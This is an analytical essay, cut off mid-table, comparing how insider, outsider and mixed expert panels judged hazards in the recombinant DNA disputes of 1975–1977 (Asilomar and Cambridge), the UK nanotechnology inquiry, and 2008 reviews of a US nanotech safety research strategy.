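# How expert panels judged the hazards of their own fields, compared with panels that included outsiders

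## Insider and outsider panels, and the recombinant DNA precedent of 1975–1977

When a new technology causes alarm, a government, scientific academy or company often convenes a panel to judge how dangerous it is. Some panels consist of people who work on the technology, some of people who do not, and many of both. Different panels may therefore reach different conclusions about the same hazard. In February 1975 molecular biologists met in California to judge the dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Less than two years later nine residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, including a hospital administrator who was a nun, a structural engineer and a former mayor, judged the same kind of research. These cases, and later panels on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, geoengineering and artificial intelligence, raise the question of whether a panel's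 membership predicts its conclusions, and in particular whether those conclusions are reassuring.

### Insiders, outsiders and reassurance

Nearly all members of an insider panel research, build or fund the technology under review. Most members of an outsider panel have no career or financial stake in it. A mixed panel combines practitioners with substantial numbers of people from other disciplines, regulators or public interest groups. Some arrangements fall between these categories, such as the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator to whom an AI company gives access similar to that of its staff.

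Scientists with no stake in a technology can know more about its hazards than the scientists who develop it. Upstream scientists develop a technology, and downstream scientists study its effects on health, the environment or society. A specialist in gut infections, for example, may have no grant that depends on gene splicing and still know more than a gene splicer about how an escaped bacterium would spread.

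A "reassuring" conclusion can mean that a panel thought the hazard unlikely, thought present controls sufficient, or saw no need for restriction. A panel can think an accident improbable and still want new rules because the accident would be so bad. It can think a hazard serious but already well controlled. It can also admit that it does not know how large the hazard is and recommend no restriction for that reason. A reassuring conclusion may be correct, so if insiders reassure more often than outsiders do, that alone does not show which group is wrong.

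There are obvious reasons to expect insiders to judge their own field safe. Their salaries and grants, and sometimes the value of their shares, depend on the work continuing. During the recombinant DNA dispute, *Dealing With Experts*, by the left-wing American scientists' group Science for the People, attributed researchers' undue optimism to careers, publications and recognition. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), a scientist argued that review committees need people from other fields because "we can hardly trust ourselves to be altruistic" about our own work. Loyalty also encourages leniency, since the colleague whose experiment looks reckless may review a panelist's next grant application. People who fear a field also tend not to enter it, so even an honest insider panel, uninfluenced by money or loyalty, can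 start out calmer than a random group of scientists would.

But insiders also see problems first. They know which safety procedures people skip and which results nobody can explain, and outsiders mostly learn such things from them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gave this idea its best-known form, the "certainty trough", in his work on nuclear missile guidance. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) plots people's uncertainty about a body of knowledge against their distance from where it is produced. Those who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain, because they have watched the measurements go wrong. Uncertainty is lowest among those who are committed to the technology and rely on the results without producing them. It rises again among people alienated from the enterprise or committed to a rival one.

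If that is right, the kind of insider on a panel matters. A bench scientist and the manager of a funding programme both have a stake, but the manager is at the bottom of the trough, so a panel of managers should be more reassuring than a panel of experimenters. However, the pattern does not always hold. Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found that makers and users of models were hard to tell apart and that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting faults in their own models.

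### What else could explain a difference

Two panels never differ only in their membership. One confounder is the remit, which sets the questions a panel must answer and those it must leave out. A panel asked how research should proceed will rarely recommend stopping it. The sponsor may want reassurance or grounds to act, and whoever picks the members can choose cautious insiders or sympathetic outsiders. The kind of hazard also matters, since a researcher may judge an accident in her own laboratory differently from misuse by a stranger or damage to a distant ecosystem. The available evidence can differ too. A panel that meets before anyone has data can only guess, and one that meets three years later may be less worried simply because the data have arrived.

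A comparison is more useful the more of these factors it holds constant. The best evidence comes from paired reviews, in which two or more panels of different composition judge the same document or the same research. Comparisons between panels that examined one technology within a year or two of each other, but under different remits, are somewhat weaker evidence. Comparisons between panels on one technology many years apart are weaker still, and a simple count across technologies is weakest, because it compares, for example, a panel on nanoparticles with one on reflecting sunlight. A split within a single panel is also useful because the members share a remit, a sponsor and most of the evidence, though one dissenter is a very small sample. Surveys of upstream and downstream scientists reach far more people than any panel, but respondents fill in a questionnaire rather than sign a report.

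The two recombinant DNA panels are not quite a paired review, because they considered the same kind of experiment 22 months apart and the second panel could consult rules derived from the first panel's work.

### Asilomar, February 1975

Researchers in the field were the first to raise the alarm over recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He planned to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from Berg's graduate student and telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson was not a neutral source, since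 he directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from 1975 to 1981.

Two years later participants at a specialist conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the hazards, and Berg became its chairman. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed halt to a line of research or to its use. It covered experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and experiments that would splice DNA from animal viruses into other viruses or into plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can pass between bacteria. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, recalled that researchers universally observed it. The committee also asked for an international meeting, which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference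 Center in California. (A panel of AI researchers met on the same grounds in 2009.)

The Asilomar conference was clearly an insider panel. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited people chosen by the session chairmen, people doing or considering recombinant DNA work, and experts who could help assess its hazards. Berg made the final decisions on the list. The National Cancer Institute, which is part of the NIH, and the National Science Foundation paid for the conference, and both also funded molecular biology. A few lawyers spoke. Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that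 the moratorium should continue until the public had a say. Participants received copies on the third morning, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

In the summary statement of the Asilomar Conference, the insiders wrote that the hazards had proved extremely difficult to evaluate, and that "it is this ignorance that has compelled us" to advise considerable caution. They concluded that most of the work could resume, but only behind barriers that matched the estimated risk. They set out four levels of physical containment, ranging from laboratory coats and a ban on eating or smoking at the bench to air locks, negative pressure and showers on the way out. The conference also added biological barriers: host bacteria and carriers of DNA that scientists had deliberately crippled so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

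The participants acknowledged that the assignments were provisional and that many of the hazards might turn out smaller than they then suspected. Splicing DNA between bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only the minimum level of containment. Most work with DNA from cold-blooded animals was assigned to the low-risk level. DNA from mammals and birds, especially primates, required moderate-risk facilities and weakened hosts, because the participants thought it might carry hidden viruses able to infect people. They put off cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

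Before the vote, working groups had drafted proposals for their own specialities, and these insiders disagreed with one another. The group on plasmids and bacterial viruses, five specialists judging their own material, produced the most conservative report of the meeting. The animal virus group took nearly the opposite position. All but one of its members concluded, in a two-page report, that existing National Cancer Institute guidelines for tumour viruses were adequate, except for highly pathogenic viruses. This was the second kind of reassurance, that present controls suffice, and it came from people judging organisms they handled every day. The dissenter was Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist who worked on SV40 hybrids and had already argued with James Watson over the precautions for sharing them. Lewis wrote a minority report asking that such experiments wait for safer carriers of DNA. He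 got much of what he asked for. A day later the group endorsed biological as well as physical containment, and the final statement required crippled hosts for most animal virus work.

On the last day Berg called for a show of hands, and only four or five people opposed the provisional statement. Three of them were prominent. Joshua Lederberg had worried that the plasmid group's proposals would harden into law. Watson, who had helped start the moratorium, had wanted it lifted without that group's categories of restriction. Stanley Cohen, a member of the plasmid group, would not support wording he had not seen.

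The scientists voted partly against their own interest, since many of them went home to look for containment facilities they did not have. But the vote also protected self-governance, in which a research community sets and enforces its own rules, so an insider panel's caution does not prove that its members are disinterested. The night before, the lawyers had described liability suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the scientists' experiments. According to Fredrickson, the scientists then united to show that they could finish what they had begun. Moderate restrictions were a reasonable concession to keep control of their own research. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer counted the avoidance of restrictive national legislation among the results.

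The agenda was also narrow. Berg and Singer confirm that the organisers deliberately left out the ethical and legal implications of engineering plants, animals and humans, partly for lack of time and partly because such applications seemed remote. The lawyers' session dealt with responsibility for the experiments at hand. Large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture received little more than a warning that serious problems might arise.

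The participants also admitted that the molecular biologists who built recombinant organisms did not generally study how those organisms survived in nature. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes many people entering the field as biochemists who treated viruses more or less as chemical reagents and lacked a microbiologist's safety habits. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked members of the plasmid group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They conceded that they had too little such experience.

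Anderson thought this gap had made the conference nervous rather than complacent. He and a colleague presented evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. He later called the participants "innocents abroad" who were considering hazards not known to exist. A French participant, Philippe Kourilsky, regretted the absence of a different group, ecologists with a global view, who might well have argued for more caution.

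### Cambridge, 1976–1977

The NIH adopted the provisional statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended, and published full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Biomedical researchers made up most of the committee that drafted them (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by the strength of their physical barriers, with a separate scale for biological containment. By then Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, some of its biologists were objecting, and a local weekly had put the dispute on its cover. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge and a longtime opponent of the university, took the dispute to the city council. On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and for a board to review the matter, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

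Sullivan (1976), the city manager, explained in a letter to the council why he chose Cambridge citizens as members. He had rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He had also rejected a panel of supporters, opponents and neutrals because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the rest. The nine people on his list were the city's health commissioner, a member of a neighbourhood committee, the nun, the Tufts University policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky, a businessman and former mayor, the structural engineer, a former city councillor, a physician certified in infectious diseases, and a public health nurse.

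No member of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, which makes it an outsider panel. But some members came with relevant training or existing views. The physician had the kind of downstream training that Anderson had found lacking at Asilomar, and Krimsky was aligned with Science for the People, according to Scheffler. The board's sponsor was not neutral either. In a letter, Sullivan mentioned the problems that arise when scientists with an interest in experiments also control them.

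The panel had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Members met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, hearing scientists from both sides. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They decided that the research had to be safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". Like the organisers at Asilomar, they set aside the philosophical questions about genetic engineering as outside their charge.

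The board unanimously let the research go ahead. Its report of December 1976 accepted the NIH guidelines and added conditions. The City of Cambridge made these law in February by a vote of 9–0, in its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). P3 experiments had to use a weakened host organism that the NIH had certified at EK2, the second grade of biological containment, or higher. Laboratories had to test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to monitor whether the organisms survived in their workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses to the city. Each university's safety committee needed a member from the community. The ordinance also created a city biohazards committee and banned any experiment that required more than P3 and EK2.

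Contemporaries disagreed about how much stricter the city's guidelines were than the NIH's. The Crimson described them as only slightly more stringent. David Baltimore, the MIT virologist who had helped to organise Asilomar, complained to his provost that the city forbade research that the NIH allowed and he wanted to do. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Both accounts can be true, since most of the text was the NIH's but the additions still stopped particular experiments.

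In the recombinant DNA case, the insiders restricted their own work and the outsiders let it resume, contrary to the simple expectation that insiders will approve a technology and outsiders will try to stop it. The two panels were nonetheless much alike on the three judgments. Neither declared the hazard unlikely, thought the controls it found in place were enough, or considered restrictions unnecessary.

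The lay board was a little stricter, as expected. It reported that its broad membership had kept out an "empathy factor", the worry that the universities would lose money or researchers, and it did not want such decisions left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". That explanation is plausible, though the board was describing its own merits. The board may also have been stricter because it started from a finished set of rules, and reviewers who don't bear the burden of an extra precaution will usually find one to add.

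The outsiders also relied on the insiders for their facts. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favoured the research made the more polished case and had the existing data on their side. It is hard to tell now how much the polish, rather than the evidence, influenced the verdict. But the losing side did not think the hearing was rigged. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1977 that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, were both impressed with the board's work.

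### How the rules loosened

Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth dismissed the fear that *E. coli* K-12 might become an epidemic pathogen. The plasmid group had partly worked through the reasoning before Asilomar, but the conference had no time to absorb it. Federal restrictions changed little until the end of 1978 and were then relaxed in stages. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, some were taught in good high schools, and Berg and Singer could write that millions had been done without any documented hazard to public health. They were defending their own conference, but a single well-documented outbreak would have refuted their claim.

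Both panels were more cautious than the hazard turned out to require, and Anderson, the infectious disease specialist who so irritated the molecular biologists, was closer to the truth than most of them. Their caution was not foolish given what people knew in 1975. But the insider panel most obviously lacked expertise in infectious disease, and adding Anderson, at least, would have made it less worried.

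Krimsky later listed the faults of Asilomar as a model for policy, including how it selected participants, limited discussion and handled dissent. He suggested that the organisers could have asked infectious disease and immunology bodies for nominations, and approached environmental and occupational health groups. He granted that opening the meeting this way would have risked losing control of the issues.

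Local rules in Massachusetts developed differently from the federal ones. Cambridge accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and by the next year its biohazards committee had too few members to function. Biogen, a biotechnology firm, got the rules revived because it wanted a laboratory near Harvard and MIT and preferred strict, settled regulation to the uncertainty in neighbouring towns. The city passed a revised ordinance in 1981 with a separate process for large-scale work, which the Asilomar conference had mostly put off addressing. A year later a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president sampled water from the sewers. By 2024 about ninety communities in Greater Boston had recombinant DNA rules.

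## Nanotechnology, 2003–2006: the Royal Society inquiry

Nanotechnology covers materials and devices smaller than about 100 nanometres, or 100 billionths of a metre. Familiar chemicals can behave differently at that size, partly because a gram of fine powder has far more surface than a gram of coarse powder. By 2003 people had two separate fears about the field. One was that microscopic machines able to copy themselves would escape and consume everything on the planet to make more copies, a scenario nicknamed "grey goo". The other was that manufactured nanoparticles, which some sunscreens already contained, might harm people who inhaled them or absorbed them through the skin.

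The same members of the Royal Society inquiry judged both hazards, under the same sponsor and remit, so a change of membership cannot explain any difference in their level of concern.

### Grey goo and the quarrel over who was an insider

The grey goo scenario came from the American engineer Eric Drexler. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by positioning molecules precisely, and warned that self-copying machines might run out of control. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* attributes much of the public's doubt about the field to this scenario, and reports that many scientists thought Drexler's machines too absurd to consider.

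Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that a machine controlling every atom in a chemical reaction would need more "fingers" than could fit in the space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that the design had no such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that assemble proteins according to instructions. In *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, Smalley answered that those machines work in water and cannot make most of the materials Drexler wanted, and accused Drexler of frightening children.

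Drexler and Smalley were also fighting over who could speak for nanotechnology. Drexler had made the word popular, but chemists and materials scientists had the laboratories and the grants. The New Atlantis' *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* argues that the US Congress wanted some federal money to go to molecular manufacturing, but that virtually all of it went to more mundane research. The funded researchers therefore treated Drexler, who had raised the alarm about grey goo, as an outsider, and they had reason to, since grey goo was bad publicity. Both men had a stake in the dispute. Drexler's reputation depended on molecular manufacturing being possible, and Smalley had co-founded a company that made carbon nanotubes, tiny rolled-up sheets of carbon that toxicologists were starting to worry about.

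Drexler then softened his position. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that machines that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient. Nobody would therefore have an incentive to build anything like a runaway replicator, Drexler wrote in *You have been 'grey gooed'*. The press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), made this sound like a full retraction, but Drexler still held that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators.

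### The inquiry and its members

The UK government commissioned the inquiry from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering in June 2003. The two academies were to define nanotechnology, summarise the science, forecast applications, identify health, environmental, ethical and social implications, and say where new regulation should be considered. The government wanted to avoid another dispute like the recent bitter ones over "mad cow" disease and genetically modified (GM) food.

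The working group was a mixed panel of 14 members. About half, judging by their posts, worked in or close to the field, including the directors of two national nanotechnology research collaborations, physicists and materials scientists, and a scientist from the chemical company ICI. The chair, Ann Dowling, was a mechanical engineer. The others included Deirdre Hutton, who chaired the National Consumer Council; the environmental campaigner Jonathon Porritt; the philosopher Onora O'Neill; the risk psychologist Nick Pidgeon; and Anthony Seaton, a physician who specialised in occupational disease and brought the sort of downstream expertise that Asilomar had lacked. No member represented Drexler's side of the argument.

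Some people expected the inquiry to be a whitewash. *Moving engagement "upstream"?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007) reports 24 interviews with scientists, campaigners, officials and others, held in the six months after the inquiry ended. One campaigner had assumed that the government was handing the matter to a trusted party that would say what ministers wanted. Several sceptics changed their expectations when they learned who was on the working group, and most of the initial sceptics thought that the final report reflected the group's unusual membership. Pidgeon had sat on the inquiry he was studying, so some caution is warranted, though the critical remarks in the interviews suggest that people spoke freely.

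The group took written and oral evidence, held workshops with industry, regulators and campaigners, and commissioned a survey of the British public, in which only 29% had heard of nanotechnology. It published its evidence online during the inquiry.

### Two hazards, two verdicts

The working group discussed grey goo in a few sentences of its summary and in a separate annex to the full report. It found no evidence that anyone would develop mechanical self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and noted that none of the industrial representatives it met had raised the idea. The group treated the hazard as unlikely and proposed no controls specific to it.

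The group was much more worried about nanoparticles, though only about free particles and nanotubes. It thought that many nanotechnologies posed no new health risk, and that particles fixed inside a solid material were unlikely to come loose. Few researchers had studied what happens when people inhale manufactured nanoparticles or nanotubes, so the group reasoned by analogy from polluted city air and mineral dusts in workplaces. It concluded that at least some nanoparticles would be more toxic than the same mass of larger particles of the same chemical, because of their greater surface area, and that they would probably enter cells more easily. Nanotubes are long and thin, like asbestos fibres, and might be harmful in the same way, although early studies suggested that they did not readily become airborne as single fibres.

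The group considered the British and European regulatory frameworks broad and flexible enough for the time being, but found a gap in them. A company that began making an approved chemical as nanoparticles did not have to test it again. The group recommended that regulators treat such particles as new substances, that a scientific committee assess them before they went into consumer products, and that ingredient lists mention them. It also found that industry had done much of the safety research on cosmetic ingredients without publishing it, and asked for the data and methods to be made public.

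The group recommended fairly strong restrictions. It said that factories and laboratories should treat manufactured nanoparticles as if they were hazardous and keep them out of waste. It also recommended avoiding their release into the environment as far as possible, because there was virtually no information about their effects on other species. Some engineers wanted to inject free nanoparticles into polluted groundwater to clean it, and the group wanted this prohibited until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

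Even so, the group saw no case for a moratorium on making nanomaterials, provided that the regulation and research it had recommended went ahead. One member pointed out in Physics World that a lack of evidence of risk does not show that there is no risk.

### What scientists said without the outsiders

Early in the inquiry, the academies held a workshop for 42 scientists and engineers from universities and industry, which offers a rough test of whether the consumer advocate, the campaigner and the physician made the difference to the inquiry's judgement. According to the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought that self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some of the nanotechnology experts wanted more assessment of nanotubes and other nanoparticles, which they thought might be hazardous in unpredictable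 ways. Participants also worried that regulations ignored particle size, and some criticised large companies for becoming less open about their research.

Before the mixed panel reported, the workshop's scientists were already calm about grey goo and uneasy about nanoparticles. The panel was more guarded about grey goo. It found "no evidence" that it would appear in the foreseeable future, which is a much weaker claim than the scientists' "physically impossible". The panel was also readier to act on nanoparticles, asking for restrictions while the research the scientists wanted was going on. Some of the difference must come from the remits, because the workshop's main job was to forecast developments over 20 years, while the panel had to say where regulation was needed.

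The early American workshops on the societal implications of nanotechnology are harder to classify. The first took place in September 2000 at the National Science Foundation, which funded the field, and two of the foundation's officials edited the proceedings. The contributors included social scientists as well as nanotechnologists and people from industry. The participants recommended that research on social effects and better education accompany the investment, and did not propose restrictions. Smalley argued in his contribution against the fear of nanobots.

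The US National Research Council examined Drexler's idea more closely as part of a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. Its committee was asked to determine whether molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, was technically feasible for manufacturing. The Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) describes how the committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and then split the task in two, which allowed it to consider molecular manufacturing as well. The committee found self-assembly feasible for simple materials and devices, but nobody had demonstrated it for complex ones, and errors become more likely as complexity grows. It neither endorsed nor ruled out Drexler's ideas about molecular manufacturing. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems might achieve, and favoured funding experiments to test the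 theory. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, presented this as encouragement in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

The technical committee had time to examine the question and ended up less certain than the scientists at the British workshop, which fits MacKenzie's certainty trough reasonably well. Most nanoscientists worked near molecular manufacturing but not on it, and that slight distance may have made them confident about it. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon interviewed a nanoscientist from the working group who called Drexler's view "purely science fiction" and had hoped the inquiry would remove the hype. The panel's outsiders had nobody on the panel to argue the other side on this hazard, whereas on toxicity they had Seaton, and some of the practitioners already agreed with him.

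The mixed panel was therefore cautious about nanoparticles and reassuring about self-replicating machines. Its composition explains neither judgment very well. The evidence explains more, because the panel could draw on known diseases from air pollution and asbestos when it judged nanoparticles, while nobody had built anything resembling a self-replicating machine.

### How campaigners and the government responded

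The ETC Group, a Canadian-based campaign organisation, had been calling for a moratorium since mid-2002. Its *UK Report* (2004), published on the same day as the inquiry's conclusions, welcomed the precautions and said that they vindicated the group's concerns. It attributed the refusal of a moratorium more to politics than to science, and asked whether requiring a full safety assessment before sale was effectively a moratorium. The question was fair, because a ban on selling an ingredient until a committee approves it differs from a moratorium mainly in applying to one product at a time. Britain's Trades Union Congress backed the inquiry's report and demanded strong rules to protect workers.

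ETC also objected to how the panel had dismissed self-replication. The panel had treated nanotechnology and genetic modification as separate subjects, but ETC argued that researchers were already combining the two to make hybrid materials and organisms. Living things already copy themselves, so showing that mechanical replicators of the kind Drexler described are remote does not rule out biological ones. Jim Thomas of ETC nevertheless wrote in *Nanotech report raises red flags* (2004) that ministers had expected the Royal Society to rubber-stamp the technology and that the attempt had backfired.

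The government replied in February 2005. It promised a committee to examine existing regulations and upgrade them if necessary, but set aside no new money for research on health hazards. Peplow (2005), in *Britain balks at funding safety research*, quoted Dowling asking why it should take so long to support research that the government called urgent. Richard Jones, a nanotechnology researcher in Sheffield, and Doug Parr, the chief scientist of Greenpeace UK, were just as impatient and made much the same complaint.

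By October 2006 the two academies were openly frustrated. In the Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2006), they reported that regulators could not tell whether the rules were adequate until research filled gaps in knowledge, and that the government was not paying for enough of that research. Officials had also concluded that they could not prohibit the release of free nanoparticles without evidence of harm, so they were relying on companies to refrain. The panel's main environmental precaution therefore had no legal force, and its condition for rejecting a moratorium was largely unmet. The academies had an interest in calling for more research funding, since they wanted £5–6 million a year for a research centre and the money would have gone to scientists. But a government-funded people's inquiry on cleaning up polluted land independently supported them on the main point,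 recommending that nobody use nanoparticles for this purpose until their long-term effects were known.

### What later evidence showed

Later evidence supported the warning for some kinds of nanotube. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues, including Seaton, injected nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring, much as long asbestos fibres do, but short or tangled ones did not. Injection bypasses the lungs, so the experiment could not show whether workers would inhale enough to fall ill. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on animal studies, and judged the evidence on the others too weak to classify them. Asbestos cancers usually take decades to appear, so a lack of known cases among nanotube workers is only mildly reassuring.

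Titanium dioxide in sunscreen proved less worrying. The panel had seen some evidence that the particles do not penetrate healthy skin, but was unsure about sun-damaged skin. The European Commission's consumer safety committee later concluded that the particles pose no risk on healthy or sunburnt skin at the concentrations in use, though it did not extend this to sprays that people might inhale. The hazard of inhaling titanium dioxide remains in dispute. The European Union classed some powders as suspected carcinogens in 2020, its General Court annulled the decision in 2022, and its highest court upheld the annulment in August 2025.

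European law slowly came into line with several of the recommendations. Since 2013 cosmetics labels have had to identify nano-sized ingredients, and since 2020 companies registering a chemical have had to supply specific safety information on its nanoforms. The 2020 rule is close to the inquiry's recommendation to treat nanoforms as new substances, but it came more than 15 years later. As for grey goo, nobody has built a mechanical self-replicating machine of the kind Drexler described. A later review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that academics paid little explicit attention to the underlying technology and still had not agreed on whether it was feasible.

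ETC complained in 2004 that the inquiry had failed to examine food production. One of the strictest measures later applied to food. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority decided that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide safe as a food additive, because the particles, some of them nano-sized, might damage DNA. The EU banned the additive in 2022. British regulators disagreed with the authority's reading of the evidence, and the additive remained legal in Great Britain.

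## Nanotechnology, 2008: three reviews of one US safety plan

After the 2004 inquiry, British scientists complained that their government would not pay for enough safety research. The US government was spending more on it each year, but critics asked whether anybody had planned the research properly. In February 2008, federal agencies published a research strategy. By December, three bodies with very different members had judged the strategy or the work behind it, which makes this a paired review.

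The three bodies judged whether the government was studying the dangers of nanomaterials in a sensible way. They were not asked how dangerous the materials were, so a reassuring conclusion means only that the present research arrangements are adequate.

### The strategy and its authors

The National Nanotechnology Initiative coordinates the nanotechnology work of 25 federal agencies, but it has no research budget and cannot tell an agency what to fund. A working group of officials from 18 agencies wrote the initiative's *Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research*. The group's co-chairs came from two regulators, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency, but its members also came from the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Defense and Energy, which were among the field's largest funders. John Marburger, director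 of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the covering letter.

The group had listed 75 research needs in 2006 and cut them to 25 priorities in 2007. The 2008 strategy arranged these in rough order over the next ten years and beyond, and named agencies to coordinate each of five categories. It also included an inventory of 246 projects that the government had funded in 2006, at a cost of $68 million:

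| Category | Projects | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and measurement | 78 | $26.6 million |
| Human health | 100 | $24.1 million |
| Environment | 49 | $12.7 million |
| Exposure of people and the environment | 5 | $1.1 million |
| Methods of managing risk | 14 | $3.3 million |

The officials concluded that the government was supporting more safety research than anyone had previously identified, and that this research was "well-distributed across key priority areas". The second conclusion is hard to reconcile with the fact that only five projects dealt with exposure.

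Outside critics had mixed views of the strategy. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund, an environmental group, wrote that month that it read more like a strategy than its predecessors but still lacked key elements (Denison 2008). The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Federal Nanotech Risk Research Plan Still Comes Up Short* (2008) estimated that only 40% of the listed projects were highly relevant to risk.

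### April: the auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its auditors had no stake in nanotechnology, so they resembled an outsider panel, although they were professional auditors. In *Accuracy of Data on Federally Funded Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2008), presented to a Senate subcommittee on 24 April, they called the process for identifying and ranking research needs reasonable and coordination between the agencies generally effective. The finding on coordination relied partly on interviews with agency officials, all of whom said they were satisfied.

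This endorsement was weaker than it sounds because the auditors judged how the agencies were preparing the strategy, not the finished strategy. The audit ran from June 2007 to February 2008 and ended just as the strategy came out.

The auditors were more critical of the agencies' figures. Five agencies had reported 119 projects in 2006 as mainly about the risks of nanotechnology, but the auditors found that 22 of them were not. Some of the 22 studied ways to use nanotechnology to filter water or clean up pollution. The auditors blamed a reporting system that offered no better category for such work, and did not accuse anyone of inflating the total. They also found that the two highest priorities in each category had only slightly more projects than the two lowest.

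The strategy's inventory was broader than the list the auditors checked because it openly included research on instruments and medical applications. The auditors counted about $30 million of research mainly concerned with risk, less than half of the strategy's $68 million.

### July: the President's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) also served as the initiative's official advisory panel. It approved its assessment at a public meeting on 8 April and sent it to President Bush on 22 July. PCAST's *Addendum to The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2008) called the approach to safety research "fundamentally sound" and the process "quite thorough and robust".

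Marburger, one of the two co-chairs who signed the letter, had also signed the covering letter to the strategy, and his office managed the initiative. He was therefore telling the President that a programme he supervised was in good order.

The council did make some criticisms. It wanted much more money for research on exposure, because companies had begun making nanomaterials and it thought workers' safety should come first. It also wanted the agencies to repeat their gap analysis every three years. But it opposed separating research on risks from research on applications, arguing that a material harmful to the body may still be valuable in a life-saving drug.

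Critics had objected to this council as a judge before it reached its verdict. Denison (2007), in *Questions for the Record to Dr. Richard A. Denison*, told a House subcommittee that only three of its 36 members had expertise in health or environmental science and that none had a background in risk science. The rest were mostly people who had developed technology or trained in materials science. Floyd Kvamme, the other co-chair, had recently given the subcommittee a list of encouraging safety studies. Denison called the list selective, and cited a review of nearly 430 papers in which the vast majority reported harm to laboratory animals or cells. (Such tests often use very high doses, so they show that a material can do harm and not that it will harm people in practice.)

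Most council members were committed to technological progress but did not do toxicology, so MacKenzie would place them at the bottom of his certainty trough. Marburger's position is a simpler explanation for the friendly tone, and the letter alone cannot show which mattered more.

### December: the Research Council

The initiative's own coordination office had asked for the third review in 2007 and paid for it. The National Research Council (2009) appointed a mixed panel of 15 people. Its nanoscientists included Moungi Bawendi of MIT, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on quantum dots; Mark Ratner of Northwestern University, a pioneer of molecular electronics; and Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University. Günter Oberdörster, who studied the effects of inhaled particles, was one of several toxicologists. Other members included Tina Bahadori of the American Chemistry Council, an industry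 association; John Balbus of the Environmental Defense Fund; Andrew Maynard of the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, home of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies; and a California state regulator.

The panel released its findings on 10 December 2008 and published the final version as the National Research Council's *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2009). It listed nine things such a strategy needs in the chapter *Elements of an Effective Nanotechnology Risk-Research Strategy*, then applied them to the federal strategy in the next chapter, *Evaluation of the Federal Strategy*.

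| Element | What the panel looked for | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | The ultimate purpose of the research | Several statements of purpose, but no picture of what people should know in 5 or 10 years |
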